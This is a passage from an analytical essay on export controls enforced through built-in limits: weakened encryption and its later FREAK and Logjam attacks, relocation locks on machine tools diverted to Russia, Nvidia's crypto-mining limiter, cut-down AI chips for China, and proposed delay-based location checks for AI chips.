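AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the chip, a telephone device that cost more than $1,000. In early 1993, the government planned to buy 9,000 of them. According to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, the government became the only major customer, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years. Officials proposed several successors to the chip under the name "key recovery" but gave up by the end of the 1990s.

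### Rules about removability

A government that exempts a product because of a built-in limit has to decide how hard that limit must be to get around. Encryption rules are unusual in addressing this directly, through the Cryptography Note, the idea of "cryptographic activation" and the control of "open cryptographic interfaces".

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on the Cryptography Note in 1998, and the United States adopted it in 2000. It exempts products that anyone can buy from retail stock and install without much help. The Commerce Department's *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000) lists two further conditions: keys of no more than 64 bits, and encryption functions that "cannot be easily changed by the user". The document does not define "easily" in terms of time, money or skill. An export browser that a free program could upgrade in a few minutes would be hard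 to defend under this test, as would refusal training in an open-weight AI model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) removed the 64-bit cap but kept the condition about users. Products with strong encryption could now qualify after a 30-day review, so the condition no longer kept encryption weak. Its remaining purpose was presumably to ensure that customers used each product as officials had reviewed it.

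In 2000, officials controlled a product with "dormant" encryption even if it could not encrypt anything until the manufacturer activated it. Under current guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Cryptographic Activation*, the main encryption entry does not control such a product until someone activates the encryption. The manufacturer must bind the activation mechanism to a single device or customer, so a key that leaks from one buyer should not unlock other buyers' copies. If the lock does not use a "secure mechanism", BIS treats the product as if the encryption were already usable.

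This test is better than the one for 9-hertz cameras, which need no lock. The guidance does not specify how long a lock must withstand attack, though it mentions digitally signed certificates and licence keys tied to serial numbers as possible mechanisms. As with frequency converters, anything that lifts the limit is also controlled. The Bureau of Industry and Security has a separate entry for items that activate encryption above the controlled level, generally keys longer than 56 bits.

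An open cryptographic interface is a place in a product where customers can insert encryption without the manufacturer's help. Officials also called this "crypto-with-a-hole". For example, a company might export an e-mail program that has no encryption but accepts any encryption module. A customer could then add a strong module from another country, even though the company had exported no strong encryption. A manufacturer can close the interface by making the program accept only modules that the manufacturer has digitally signed.

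The US government was stricter about open interfaces, which let customers add their own encryption, than about strong encryption itself. Under the rules of 2000 and 2002, an exporter could send a finished 128-bit product to a private company in Brazil after a technical review. The exporter needed a licence to send the same company a product with an open interface, unless the company was a subsidiary of an American firm. This makes sense from an official's point of view, because reviewers can examine a finished product but not what a customer may add to it later.

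### The end of the limits

The United States relaxed its controls in stages. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2010), commercial encryption moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list in December 1996. The important change came in January 2000, when the bureau, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, issued *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). This rule let companies export encryption of any strength to private customers in most countries after a technical review.

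In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration further loosened the rules for exports to the European Union and eight other partners, including Japan and Australia. Exporters could ship most products there, even to government customers, as soon as they filed a classification request. The Commerce Department now officially cited competition from foreign products as a reason for dropping the limit, because the EU was easing trade in encryption among its members and the same partners, and the US government had promised that American exporters would not be at a disadvantage.

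In 2010 BIS replaced most of the remaining 30-day reviews with self-classification by exporters. BIS states in its current guidance that no level of encryption is "unexportable" under the main licence exception, although some products still need a licence for some destinations.

### Export modes in 2015

By then hardly anyone needed 40-bit encryption, but many web servers still accepted it. When a browser connects to a server, they use an encryption method that both support. Administrators had left the export-grade methods switched on, perhaps to support old foreign browsers or perhaps because nobody had thought to remove them.

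In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack that let someone who could interfere with a vulnerable browser's connection to a server that still supported export-grade encryption force the two to use an export-grade RSA key. RSA is a common way of setting up a secure connection. Breaking it means factoring a very large number, so its keys are much longer than those in the table above. The export limit for RSA was 512 bits. According to Clayton's record, the first public factoring of a 512-bit RSA number, in 1999, took more than seven months and used 292 machines and a Cray supercomputer. In 2015 the researchers did it in hours, with about $100 of rented computing. Because some servers reused the same export-grade key until they restarted, an attacker could pay once and then read many connections.

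The Censys' *The FREAK Attack* page gives the shares of servers that accepted export-grade RSA on 3 March 2015 and at a later check:

| Group of servers | 3 March 2015 | Later check |
|---|---|---|
| Servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| All servers offering encrypted web connections (HTTPS) | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| HTTPS servers at the million most popular domain names | 9.6% | 8.5% |

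A connection to these servers was at risk only if the browser was vulnerable too. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Attack of the week* (2015), put the number of sites with trusted certificates at about 14 million. The vast majority of the affected ones seemed to belong to content distribution networks, companies such as Akamai that deliver other organisations' web pages. A few companies could therefore fix millions of sites, which probably explains why the first figure fell so steeply. The sites of the White House, the FBI and the NSA, where earlier officials had wanted foreigners to have weak encryption, were also affected.

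A second attack, Logjam, followed in May. It exploited the export-grade version of Diffie-Hellman, another method for agreeing on keys, in which many servers can share the same published numbers. *Imperfect forward secrecy*, the study that introduced the attack, found that 8.4 per cent of the million most popular HTTPS sites were vulnerable and that 82 per cent of vulnerable servers used the same set of 512-bit numbers. After a week of computing on one such set, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. Major browsers responded by rejecting short keys of this type.

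Both attacks could harm people who had never used an export product, including Americans with up-to-date browsers. The limit outlasted the rule that required it by about 15 years because manufacturers had built it into a shared protocol as well as their own products.

### Did the controls buy time?

Defenders of the controls can reply that the goal was never to stop everyone. Most people use software as it comes, and few would look for an add-on. According to Blaze, the threat of losing export sales discouraged companies from building strong encryption into their products and standards while engineers were designing the foundations of the web. Once the government relaxed the rules, encryption spread into more products. The controls therefore probably delayed strong encryption as a default by several years. Intelligence agencies presumably read a good deal of traffic in that time that they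 would otherwise have missed, but there is no public record of how much.

The delay mostly affected people whom nobody had a particular reason to watch. A spy or a drug trafficker had good reason to spend ten minutes getting stronger encryption. Lewis includes encryption among the technologies that Washington restricted without affecting its opponents' capabilities. That probably overstates the case, since opponents also make mistakes and use default settings.

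Blaze cites the official American wiretap report for 2010, after the controls had ended. Investigators encountered encryption in six of the 3,194 wiretaps, and it did not prevent them from obtaining the evidence in any of the six. Blaze thinks they had learned to collect messages or keys from the computers at either end. But these wiretaps were for criminal investigations, not foreign intelligence, which had more to gain from weak encryption in exported products. They also came before messaging apps began encrypting conversations by default for hundreds of millions of people.

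## Machine tools that lock when they are moved, 2007 to 2026

A relocation detector ties a product to one place without making it worse, unlike export-grade encryption, which gave foreign customers a worse product. Japanese companies began fitting these detectors to machine tools in 2007, so that a machine sold to a maker of car parts would stop working if someone resold it to a maker of missiles. The detector is part of a supplier lock meant to prevent such diversion, and Russia's arms industry has had strong reasons to get round it since 2022.

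### Why arms factories want the machines

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into shape. In computer numerical control (CNC) machines, a computer controls the motors by following a programmed design. Arms factories use CNC machines to make parts for weapons ranging from mortar shells to cruise missiles, according to *War Machine* (2024), a study by C4ADS, an American research group that investigates illicit trade. Civilian factories use the same machines to make engines and medical implants.

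IStories' *How Russia Imports Machinery for Arms Production and Can It Be Stopped*, an investigation by independent Russian journalists, explains that Soviet arms factories relied for precision on machinists who took 10 to 15 years to train. By the time the Russian government wanted to rebuild the industry, those machinists had retired or left for better pay. Learning to operate a computer-controlled (CNC) machine takes about a year. Russia made few of these machines itself, and C4ADS found that in the mid-2010s it imported as much as 90 per cent of its machine tools.

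Russia also has to keep importing machine tools, because cutters and machines wear out and the war has increased demand. IStories counted at least 6.4 billion roubles' worth of CNC machines and components in Russian customs data for 2023. Kamil Galeev, founder of Rhodus, which studies Russian missile factories, told IStories that the true amount was probably much larger because importers often describe the goods as something else.

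Machine tools are well suited to a lock based on movement because they can weigh several tonnes and stay in one spot for years, whereas phones and cameras move every day. Moving a machine tool is unusual enough to justify a call to the manufacturer.

### Sensor, lock and passcode

Yamazaki Mazak, a large Japanese manufacturer, announced detectors that lock its machine tools when they are moved in December 2007, after Japan had prosecuted Mitutoyo, a maker of measuring machines, for illegal exports. According to American Machinist's *Yamazaki initiative supports social responsibility and export compliance* (2007), a machine that has been installed or moved will not operate until someone enters the correct passcode. Only Mazak can issue the code, which changes with every move, so a smuggler cannot reuse an old one.

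Mazak was already fitting the detectors and promised to put one on every machine it made. Its American president, Brian Papke, admitted that some customers might be reluctant to buy them. Mazak went ahead even though it had competitors, which counts against the doubts of the experts in the CSIS study.

This kind of detector works without an internet connection. When the sensor detects a move, the machine stops, even if nobody in Japan knows where it is. The manufacturer gets involved when the owner asks for a new code, and must then decide whether to believe the owner's explanation.

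DMG MORI, a German-Japanese manufacturer, deals with this by sending someone to look. The procedure in DMG MORI's *Export Control* has three steps:

1. Before installation, an employee responsible for export control registers the satellite coordinates of the site and the name of the colleague who will visit it.
2. That colleague goes to the site and takes a second reading from the machine's location device.
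3. If the two readings match, the machine can be unlocked. If someone later moves it without permission, it stays deactivated.

A false address does little to defeat this procedure, because the machine has to be at that address when the visitor arrives. The visit resembles the checks BIS officers make on foreign buyers, but the company makes one for each machine it unlocks. Manufacturers of cheap equipment could not afford these visits, but a machine tool often needs a technician to install it anyway.

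The company cannot learn from the visit what will happen a year later, so it relies on the sensor in the machine, which has to keep working even if the people around it want it to fail.

### Owners with nothing to hide

Nearly all owners of these machines are ordinary businesses, and the lock applies to them too. In its notice *Manage machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024), the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (JMTBA) asks users to contact the supplier before they move, resell or export a machine with a detector, because the machine may otherwise stop working. The association gives the same advice to owners who are scrapping a machine, merging with another company, going bankrupt or evacuating a machine because of a natural disaster. The detector can also stop a machine after strong vibration, so an owner might set it off without relocating the machine.

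One company apparently discovered the lock when it moved eight Mori milling machines to another plant soon after buying them, and they would not run. This account comes from *High precision machines cannot move without the permission of the manufacturer* (2017), a blog post retelling a discussion on a machinists' forum. The details may therefore be unreliable, but the problem is what one would expect from the design.

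The greater drawback is probably dependence on the manufacturer. Someone who buys a used machine needs the manufacturer's cooperation before cutting any metal. If the manufacturer closes, leaves the country or disapproves of the new owner, the machine may be worth little more than its parts. The lock is meant to have this effect when the new owner makes missiles, but honest buyers face the same risk, which should reduce what they will pay.

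### The price of disabling a tracker

In June 2024 a journalist from IStories posed as a customer and contacted a Russian dealer in imported machine tools. An employee said that a company in a neighbouring country would pretend to be the buyer. The manufacturer would then send that company the specifications, which show whether the machine has location tracking. If the machine had tracking, the dealer would turn down the order, because the manufacturer would see that it was going to Russia and the dealer would not be able to activate it.

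This is some of the best evidence that the locks have worked. According to the employee, the dealer imported equipment and components worth 4.5 billion roubles (about $50 million) in 2023, and its financial documents listed factories that make tanks, drones and air defences among its customers.

The employee added that some very rich customers had found technicians who could disable the trackers. IStories then found a company that promised to do so for 500,000 to 1,000,000 roubles, or about $5,600 to $11,200.

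That is cheap compared with most of the machines. In *Arming the Enemy*, Morozova, Możański and Popovych (2026) found customs records of a used lathe that went to Russia for over $80,000 and a grinding machine for over $100,000, both from DMG MORI's Polish factory. The Ukrainian news site UNITED24 Media reported imports of 2,849 German machines worth $139.9 million, an average of about $49,000 each. In another article, it counted 57 machines from subsidiaries of European brands that together cost more than $26.5 million, or about $465,000 each.

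| Machine | Price | Advertised fee as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| German machines, average | $49,000 | 11–23% |
| Used lathe from Poland | $80,000 | 7–14% |
| Grinding machine from Poland | $100,000 | 6–11% |
| Machines from subsidiaries of European brands, average | $465,000 | 1–2% |

An arms factory in wartime would hardly be deterred by any of these percentages. However, the company only offered to do the work for that fee, and IStories did not have it done. The company may have been able to disable the detectors in only some models, or in none. Hiding a machine's location also may not unlock it, since the machine may still need a code from the manufacturer. Removing a relocation detector therefore costs more than $5,600, and could cost a lot more if the detector is well designed.

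If the $11,000 service had worked reliably, the dealer, whose customers were desperate, would presumably have added it to the bill instead of refusing the order. Either the service did not work very well, or enough machines without trackers were available that few buyers needed it. A good deal of evidence supports the second explanation.

### Routes that needed no unlocking

Some machines need an activation key but do not check their location. The dealer's intermediary could obtain the key for these in the ordinary way. The lock worked as designed, but the manufacturer believed it was activating a machine in the neighbouring country when the machine was in Russia. Customers who later had problems had to go through the intermediary instead of contacting the manufacturer.

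Sellers often have only documents to rely on. A Spanish dealer told IStories that it had sold a used Swiss machine to a Turkish company, which arranged the transport, and that it had received confirmation that the machine arrived in Turkey. Customs data show a Schaublin machine from a Spanish dealer entering Russia in March 2023. A working relocation detector would have been useful here because it does not depend on documents.

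Companies could also assemble machines inside Russia. DMG MORI, which had a factory in Ulyanovsk, said in October 2023 that it had not sold or imported any machines in Russia since the invasion, though it acknowledged that it had been forced to honour some pre-war contracts. Agentstvo's *One of the world's largest machine tool manufacturers might have been supplying* (2024), another investigation by independent Russian journalists, casts doubt on that statement. A Russian distributor had obtained the documents it needed to sell 42 new machines from the factory, under contracts signed in 2022 and 2023. The factory's representatives also said in court that the factory was importing components to produce metal-cutting equipment.

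The Russian state took control of the factory in February 2024. According to the Ukrainian research group StateWatch, the factory resumed making machines for the defence industry that year. Whoever runs the factory can presumably decide whether its machines have detectors, so the lock offers little protection there.

Russian buyers can also get used machines. Morozova and colleagues invented a Russian military supplier and asked a Turkish broker for a lathe from DMG MORI's Polish factory. The broker said new machines had become harder to get because sellers wanted to know the final user, and offered one that a Turkish company had barely used. Customs data showed at least 48 deliveries of that factory's machines from Turkey to Russia since the start of the war.

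These deliveries are hard to reconcile with DMG MORI's statement that all its machines have location devices. Some of the machines may be older than the devices. Others may have had their locks disabled, or may be sitting unused in Russian factories, though buyers would probably not keep paying for machines that never ran. The company told the journalists that it had always complied with export controls and sanctions, but could not rule out third parties acquiring machines and exporting them illegally.

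Finally, a factory can buy a different brand. China accounted for 62 per cent of the value of Russia's CNC machine imports, according to figures published by UNITED24 Media. Part of that share may come from foreign brands with factories in China. The best-documented case involves a Japanese company that manufactures there.

### Tsugami

Tsugami makes precision lathes, especially for small, complicated parts. On 14 August 2025 Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, described the results of a Japanese government investigation into the company. Prots (2025), in *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms*, reports that more than 300 Tsugami machines had gone missing after the company sold them to seven Chinese firms. Investigators had traced about 30 to Russia. Vlasiuk expected the others to be found there too.

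Japan's economy ministry had begun the investigation earlier that year, after a warning from Ukraine. The ministry ordered Tsugami to end its contracts with the firms involved and to stop supporting its machines in Russia, because nobody could disable them remotely.

The Insider's *Yen don't stink* shows from customs records that shipments of Tsugami machines and parts to Russia rose from $2.5 million in 2021 to $62 million in 2024. Only 4 of the 206 shipments in 2024 were of used equipment. Most shipments came through China, many of them from a single company until the United States sanctioned it in October 2024. One Russian distributor bought 87 per cent of the total. The Japanese ministry told The Insider that Japan did not export such equipment directly to Russia and that it was trying to identify the intermediaries. Tsugami did not answer The Insider's questions.

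If a machine costs around $100,000, $62 million would buy about 600 in a year. This estimate is rough because the total includes parts and prices vary widely, but 300 missing machines may be an underestimate.

Tsugami also has a factory in China, and dealers there seem to have found it easier to supply machines from that factory. Researchers for StateWatch's *"Lost" Machines* (2025) posed as buyers from a Russian radar company and wrote to a Chinese dealer. The dealer replied that it was not allowed to supply Tsugami equipment to Russia, but also discussed how to deliver it safely. It later said that it could not supply machines made in Japan but could send any model from the Chinese factory, and it asked for no information about the buyer. A lock that a manufacturer fits only at its Japanese factories would not have stopped this sale.

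Vlasiuk's statement does not show whether the missing machines had relocation detectors. A detector stops a machine without a signal from the manufacturer, so a machine can have one even if nobody can switch the machine off remotely. However, the ministry would have had less reason to order an end to support if it had thought the machines were already locked, so they most likely had no detectors or had detectors that failed.

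Stopping support is a much slower way to disable a machine. Parts wear out and software develops faults, and both are harder to fix without the manufacturer's help. But intermediaries can order spare parts under another name, and some products hardly need support. Russian suppliers told IStories that Siemens design and production software would keep working for another 10 or 15 years on permanent licences. Siemens could not switch it off because it ran on the factories' own computers, with no outside connection.

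### What Ukraine's database can and cannot measure

Ukraine's military intelligence agency has published a database of foreign equipment in Russian arms factories since July 2024. On 29 April 2026 it listed 1,635 machine tools from 444 foreign manufacturers at 218 factories, according to Business & Human Rights Centre's *Ukrainian Govt exposes foreign technology fuelling Russia's war*. The Centre had counted 1,404 machines from 378 manufacturers in November 2025. On 26 October 2026 the agency published 30 more items from factories involved in missile production, 17 of them made outside China (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's missile makers use gear from seven countries*).

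It is tempting to treat these numbers as a count of failed locks. To calculate a failure rate, we would need

failure rate = F / (F + H)

where F is the number of machines with detectors that forbidden users managed to run, and H is the number that the detectors kept from them, either by stopping the machine or by discouraging the buyer.

Neither number is in the database, which mixes any machines that belong in F with a much larger group that never had a lock to defeat. When the database held about 1,400 machines, StateWatch estimated that 80 per cent had probably reached Russia before the full-scale invasion. Many of those were legal sales, and manufacturers would have given the buyers any codes they needed. The remaining 20 per cent is about 280 machines, an unknown share of which had detectors. Morozova and colleagues give a much higher figure, which they attribute to Ukrainian services,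 of more than 1,400 machines arriving after February 2022 in breach of sanctions. The two accounts cannot both be right, and several manufacturers' replies support the earlier dates.

H is missing because a machine that never reaches Russia cannot appear in a list of machines found there. The lock succeeded when the dealer told the journalist that it could not deliver a machine with tracking, but the list cannot show that success. Its 1,635 entries could be consistent with either a perfect detector or a useless one.

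The manufacturers could fill many of these gaps, because they know which machines had detectors and which customers asked for new codes. But when Business & Human Rights Centre wrote to 425 of the companies, only 40 replied. Mazak, which began fitting detectors to every machine in 2007, did not. The most common answer was that the company had stopped doing business with Russia after the invasion. Seven companies, including DISCO of Japan and Finetech of Germany, pointed out that they had sold the listed equipment before then. One German manufacturer accused the organisation of blackmail and said it would give information only to German authorities.

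Trumpf, another German company, told IStories that it complied with sanctions but could not speak for what its buyers did with their machines. That is a fair description of an ordinary sale. But a manufacturer that installs a relocation detector keeps some control over the machine after selling it, so it is reasonable to ask whether the manufacturer used that control.

### Making the locks compulsory

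In April 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence agency proposed compulsory satellite tracking that would prevent machine tools from running without authorisation, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Exposes German, Japanese and Other Tech Still Powering Russia's War Machine*. The agency also asked for manufacturers to inspect installation sites and for stricter rules on the sale of used machines. The Ukrainian government recommends that companies have a way to shut equipment down remotely.

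If every participating country adopted such a rule, dealers could no longer choose a new machine without a tracker. This would probably do more than making Mazak's or DMG MORI's locks harder to break, because the cheapest way round those locks has been to buy a different machine. The rule would also raise demand for people who can disable trackers, which might change their prices and skills.

An arms factory can avoid remote shutdown by disconnecting its machines from the internet. A machine that needed a new code every few months would be harder to keep running in secret. But every honest factory would then depend on the manufacturer to supply codes on time, and anyone who broke into the manufacturer's systems might be able to stop production in several countries. Governments would face a similar choice with the location checks later proposed for AI chips.

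The rule would not affect machines already in Russia, or Chinese machines unless their suppliers took part. Chinese manufacturers still depend on foreign components, particularly the control system, which is the computer that runs the machine. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's War Machine Has a Western Technology Problem China Still Can't Solve* describes a Chinese machine at a Moscow trade fair in 2026 that had controls from the Japanese company FANUC, even though the machine's manufacturer had been under European Union sanctions since 2024. Putting the lock in the control system could therefore cover machines that never pass through Japan or Europe. However, FANUC and its competitors would have to know where their products end up, and nobody has established how that control system reached the Chinese manufacturer or when FANUC made it.

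## AI chips with reduced performance and location checks, 2021 to 2026

Since 2022 the United States has relied on slower versions of AI chips to keep the best ones out of China, and it is now considering requiring exported chips to include a way to verify their location. Most of these chips come from Nvidia, an American company that began by making graphics processors (GPUs) for video games. Nvidia had already built a limit into one of its products for commercial reasons, and that limit failed in an unusual way.

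### The mining limiter

In early 2021 gamers struggled to buy graphics cards because people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many. Miners earned new coins by doing enormous numbers of calculations, which graphics cards do quickly. In February Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a $329 card for gamers, with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and halved the mining speed without slowing games.

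The limiter was fairly well protected. According to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, it required a secure exchange between the chip, the card's firmware and the driver (the software a computer uses to control the card). The card accepted only drivers with Nvidia's digital signature, so an owner could not simply edit the driver.

In March Nvidia itself released a test driver for developers that lacked the complete limiter but had a valid signature. The review site Notebookcheck reported that mining speed rose from 25 million calculations a second to between 45 and 50 million. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. Smith (2021) pointed out in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the driver had no expiry date, so it would keep working on the cards. The release only partly undermined the limiter,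 because the driver was for Windows, large miners preferred Linux, and some of the other checks still worked. Smith estimated that a card without the limiter would make $5 a day in profit, enough to earn back its list price in about two months.

Later versions of the limiter worked better. In May 2021 Nvidia began selling revised cards that did not work with the faulty driver. Mining software reached about 70 per cent of the cards' full speed by August, and full speed by May 2022. The limiter therefore had some effect for about a year. That was most of the time Nvidia needed it, because Ethereum ended mining in September 2022.

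### Slower chips for China

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips working together, so the speed of the links between chips matters as well as the speed of each chip. Under the US rules of October 2022, a chip needed a licence for export to China if it could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and score at least 4,800 on a measure now called total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

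| Chip | Intended market | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | General | 600 | 4,992 |
| A800 | China | 400 | 4,992 |
| H100 | General | 900 | 15,824 |
| H800 | China | 400 | 15,824 |
| H20 | China | 900 | 2,368 |

Nvidia gave the A800 and H800 slower links between chips without reducing their processing speed for AI work. They needed no export licence because the rules covered only chips that reached the thresholds for both link speed and processing performance. In October 2023 the US government began requiring a licence based on processing performance alone, which stopped sales of both chips. Nvidia then offered the H20, which has fast links but only about 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance.

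Some customers managed well with the slow links. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software it wrote to make the best use of the limited bandwidth between them. The software reduced the effect of the limit, so DeepSeek did not have to remove it. Such workarounds are easy to overlook when estimating what it would take to remove a limit.

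Nvidia said in 2022 that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the threshold, but it has not published how it prevented this. Chipmakers often disable circuits permanently at the factory, which would be consistent with Nvidia's statement. There seems to be no public report of anyone restoring the missing performance of an A800, H800 or H20. A lack of reports was weak evidence in the case of missile makers and GPS receivers, but it is somewhat stronger evidence here that the limits held, because Chinese companies bought these chips in very large numbers and had skilled engineers and an obvious motive. A method that worked would probably have leaked, as one did for the FLIR camera.

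The US government has since changed its limits on the performance of chips sold to China. In April 2025 it barred sales of the H20 without a licence, but by August it was permitting sales again, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China*. It then decided to allow sales of the H200, which has the same processing performance as the H100 and nearly seven times that of the H20. Tang and Tran (2026) judge in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that these sales help Chinese companies train leading models in the short term without slowing China's effort to replace American chips.

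### Why nobody needed to unlock an H20

A Chinese company that wanted more performance than an H20 offered could buy a smuggled H100 and get full performance without any engineering work or risk of ruining an expensive chip. For most buyers, buying a smuggled chip was probably much cheaper than modifying one, if modification was possible at all.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, calls the diversion of chips to China indisputable but its exact volume unknown. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. At $25,000 a chip, 140,000 chips would be worth $3.5 billion. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites press reports of a vendor in Shenzhen arranging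 a shipment worth over $100 million, and of more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million going to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

Prosecutors have brought some large cases. In October 2025 a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The largest is the $2.5 billion Super Micro case. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the defendants allegedly deceived inspectors by filling a data centre with non-working replicas that had the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, while the real servers were already in China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

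Nvidia's position has also changed. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion and pointed out that one of its systems weighed nearly two tonnes. Heavy equipment can still be diverted, as the machine tools in Russian factories show. On 3 December 2026 Huang told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

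*Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (Reason, 2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in shipments they considered high-risk. Such tracking may catch a particular smuggler, but it does not scale to every chip, and it stops working once somebody finds the device.

### Measuring distance by delay

Location verification would have the chip itself provide evidence of where it is. Satellite positioning is a poor way to do this because data centres block the signals and faking them is cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites a demonstration in which the signals were faked for about $200. The study recommends measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message instead.

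Each advanced AI chip contains a secret cryptographic key. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, which shows that this particular chip has just replied. The landmark times the round trip and halves it. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond, so if the one-way time is *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most

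D = 200 × *t* kilometres

away. It may be much closer, since internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues.

Suppose the landmark is in Osaka and a Japanese company says its chip is in Tokyo. If it is, the one-way time should be about 4.665 milliseconds, the average measured between data centres in the two cities. That would place the chip within 933 kilometres of Osaka, a circle that covers most of Japan and no Chinese city. If the company has resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time is about 24.24 milliseconds and the circle's radius grows to 4,848 kilometres. The circle then includes Japan and most of China. Because the test can't rule out that the chip is in China, investigators have a reason to look for it.

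A smuggler can easily add delay, but that makes the chip appear farther away, which does not help if the rule requires a reply within a fixed time. Reducing delay is harder. A private fibre line avoids the detours and queues, and the IAPS study estimates the rent at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. But Shanghai is roughly 1,360 kilometres from Osaka, so a signal would need at least 6.8 milliseconds even on a straight fibre, too long to pass for a reply from Tokyo.

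The margin is smaller, though, for radio and laser links through the air, which can approach the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres a millisecond. At that speed, 4.665 milliseconds corresponds to 1,400 kilometres, just enough to include Shanghai. A regulator could use the higher speed in every calculation, but the IAPS study suggests that more than half of the chips whose owners report their location truthfully might then fail the check. Location checks are also harder near borders. Kaliningrad in Russia is about 100 kilometres from Gdansk in Poland, and the study estimates that a private line between them would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which is less than the price of five chips.

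Location checks that identify a chip by its key depend on that key staying secret. If someone extracts it, a machine in Tokyo can answer the check while the real chip works in Shanghai. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that Nvidia did not design its key storage to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. They propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. In a test on 24 H200s, their program matched a chip to its earlier records 98.8 per cent of the time from one run, and every time when they took the better of two runs.

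The result is promising but small, and timing is a serious problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a variation of only 1 per cent would add 29 milliseconds of uncertainty to the round trip, enough to hide a distance of 2,900 kilometres. Tee and Happel acknowledge that inconsistent timing would let a cheat hide a move. Their method may be more useful for confirming which chip is responding than for measuring its distance.

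The easiest way to avoid the check is to disconnect the chip. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a 2025 policy proposal from rebuilding.tech, argues that this would alert the authorities, because the chip would stop providing evidence that it was in a permitted place. That is true if someone has a list of the chips that should be reporting and the staff to investigate any that stop. Unlike the relocation detectors in machine tools, this kind of location check leaves the chip running at full speed wherever it is.

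It also cannot check chips before they are installed, since a chip in a warehouse or a shipping container cannot reply. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that officials also pick serial numbers at random and ask the owners to send those chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. An examination there would expose a replica with a copied sticker. They think the burden on data centres would be small, because one study found that operators already replace about 0.45 per cent of such chips each year.

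Avellar and Grunewald estimate that timing checks would cost less than $1 million for firmware development, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. CSET expects location verification to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but thinks its shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention.

### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia already has a version of this in its Fleet Intelligence software, which monitors chips in data centres and was optional at first. Early in November 2026, Nvidia reportedly made joining a monitoring programme a condition of official partner status for cloud providers in Southeast Asia (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). It went further on 30 November. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that every "neocloud" (a newer company that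 rents out AI chips) outside the United States will have to use the software.

Nvidia's location-tracking system covers more than 100,000 GPUs and combines reports from the servers with measurements of delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is a small part of what Nvidia sells in a year. Nvidia will also send people to inspect sites, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026). Combining the software with inspections makes sense because the software can direct inspectors to suspicious sites, and a replica server cannot send a signed reply.

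The requirement constrains companies that want to stay on good terms with Nvidia, but not a shell company that buys servers from a reseller and plans to disappear. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under current law Nvidia is responsible for what happens after a resale only if it knows the reseller intends to divert the chips, though it may not deliberately avoid finding out.

### The Chip Security Act

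The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make location checks compulsory. Eight House members from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. In November, negotiators were considering including it in the annual defence bill and expected a final text in December.

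The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The department may choose from several options, including timing checks and periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. The alleged replicas in the Super Micro case are an example.

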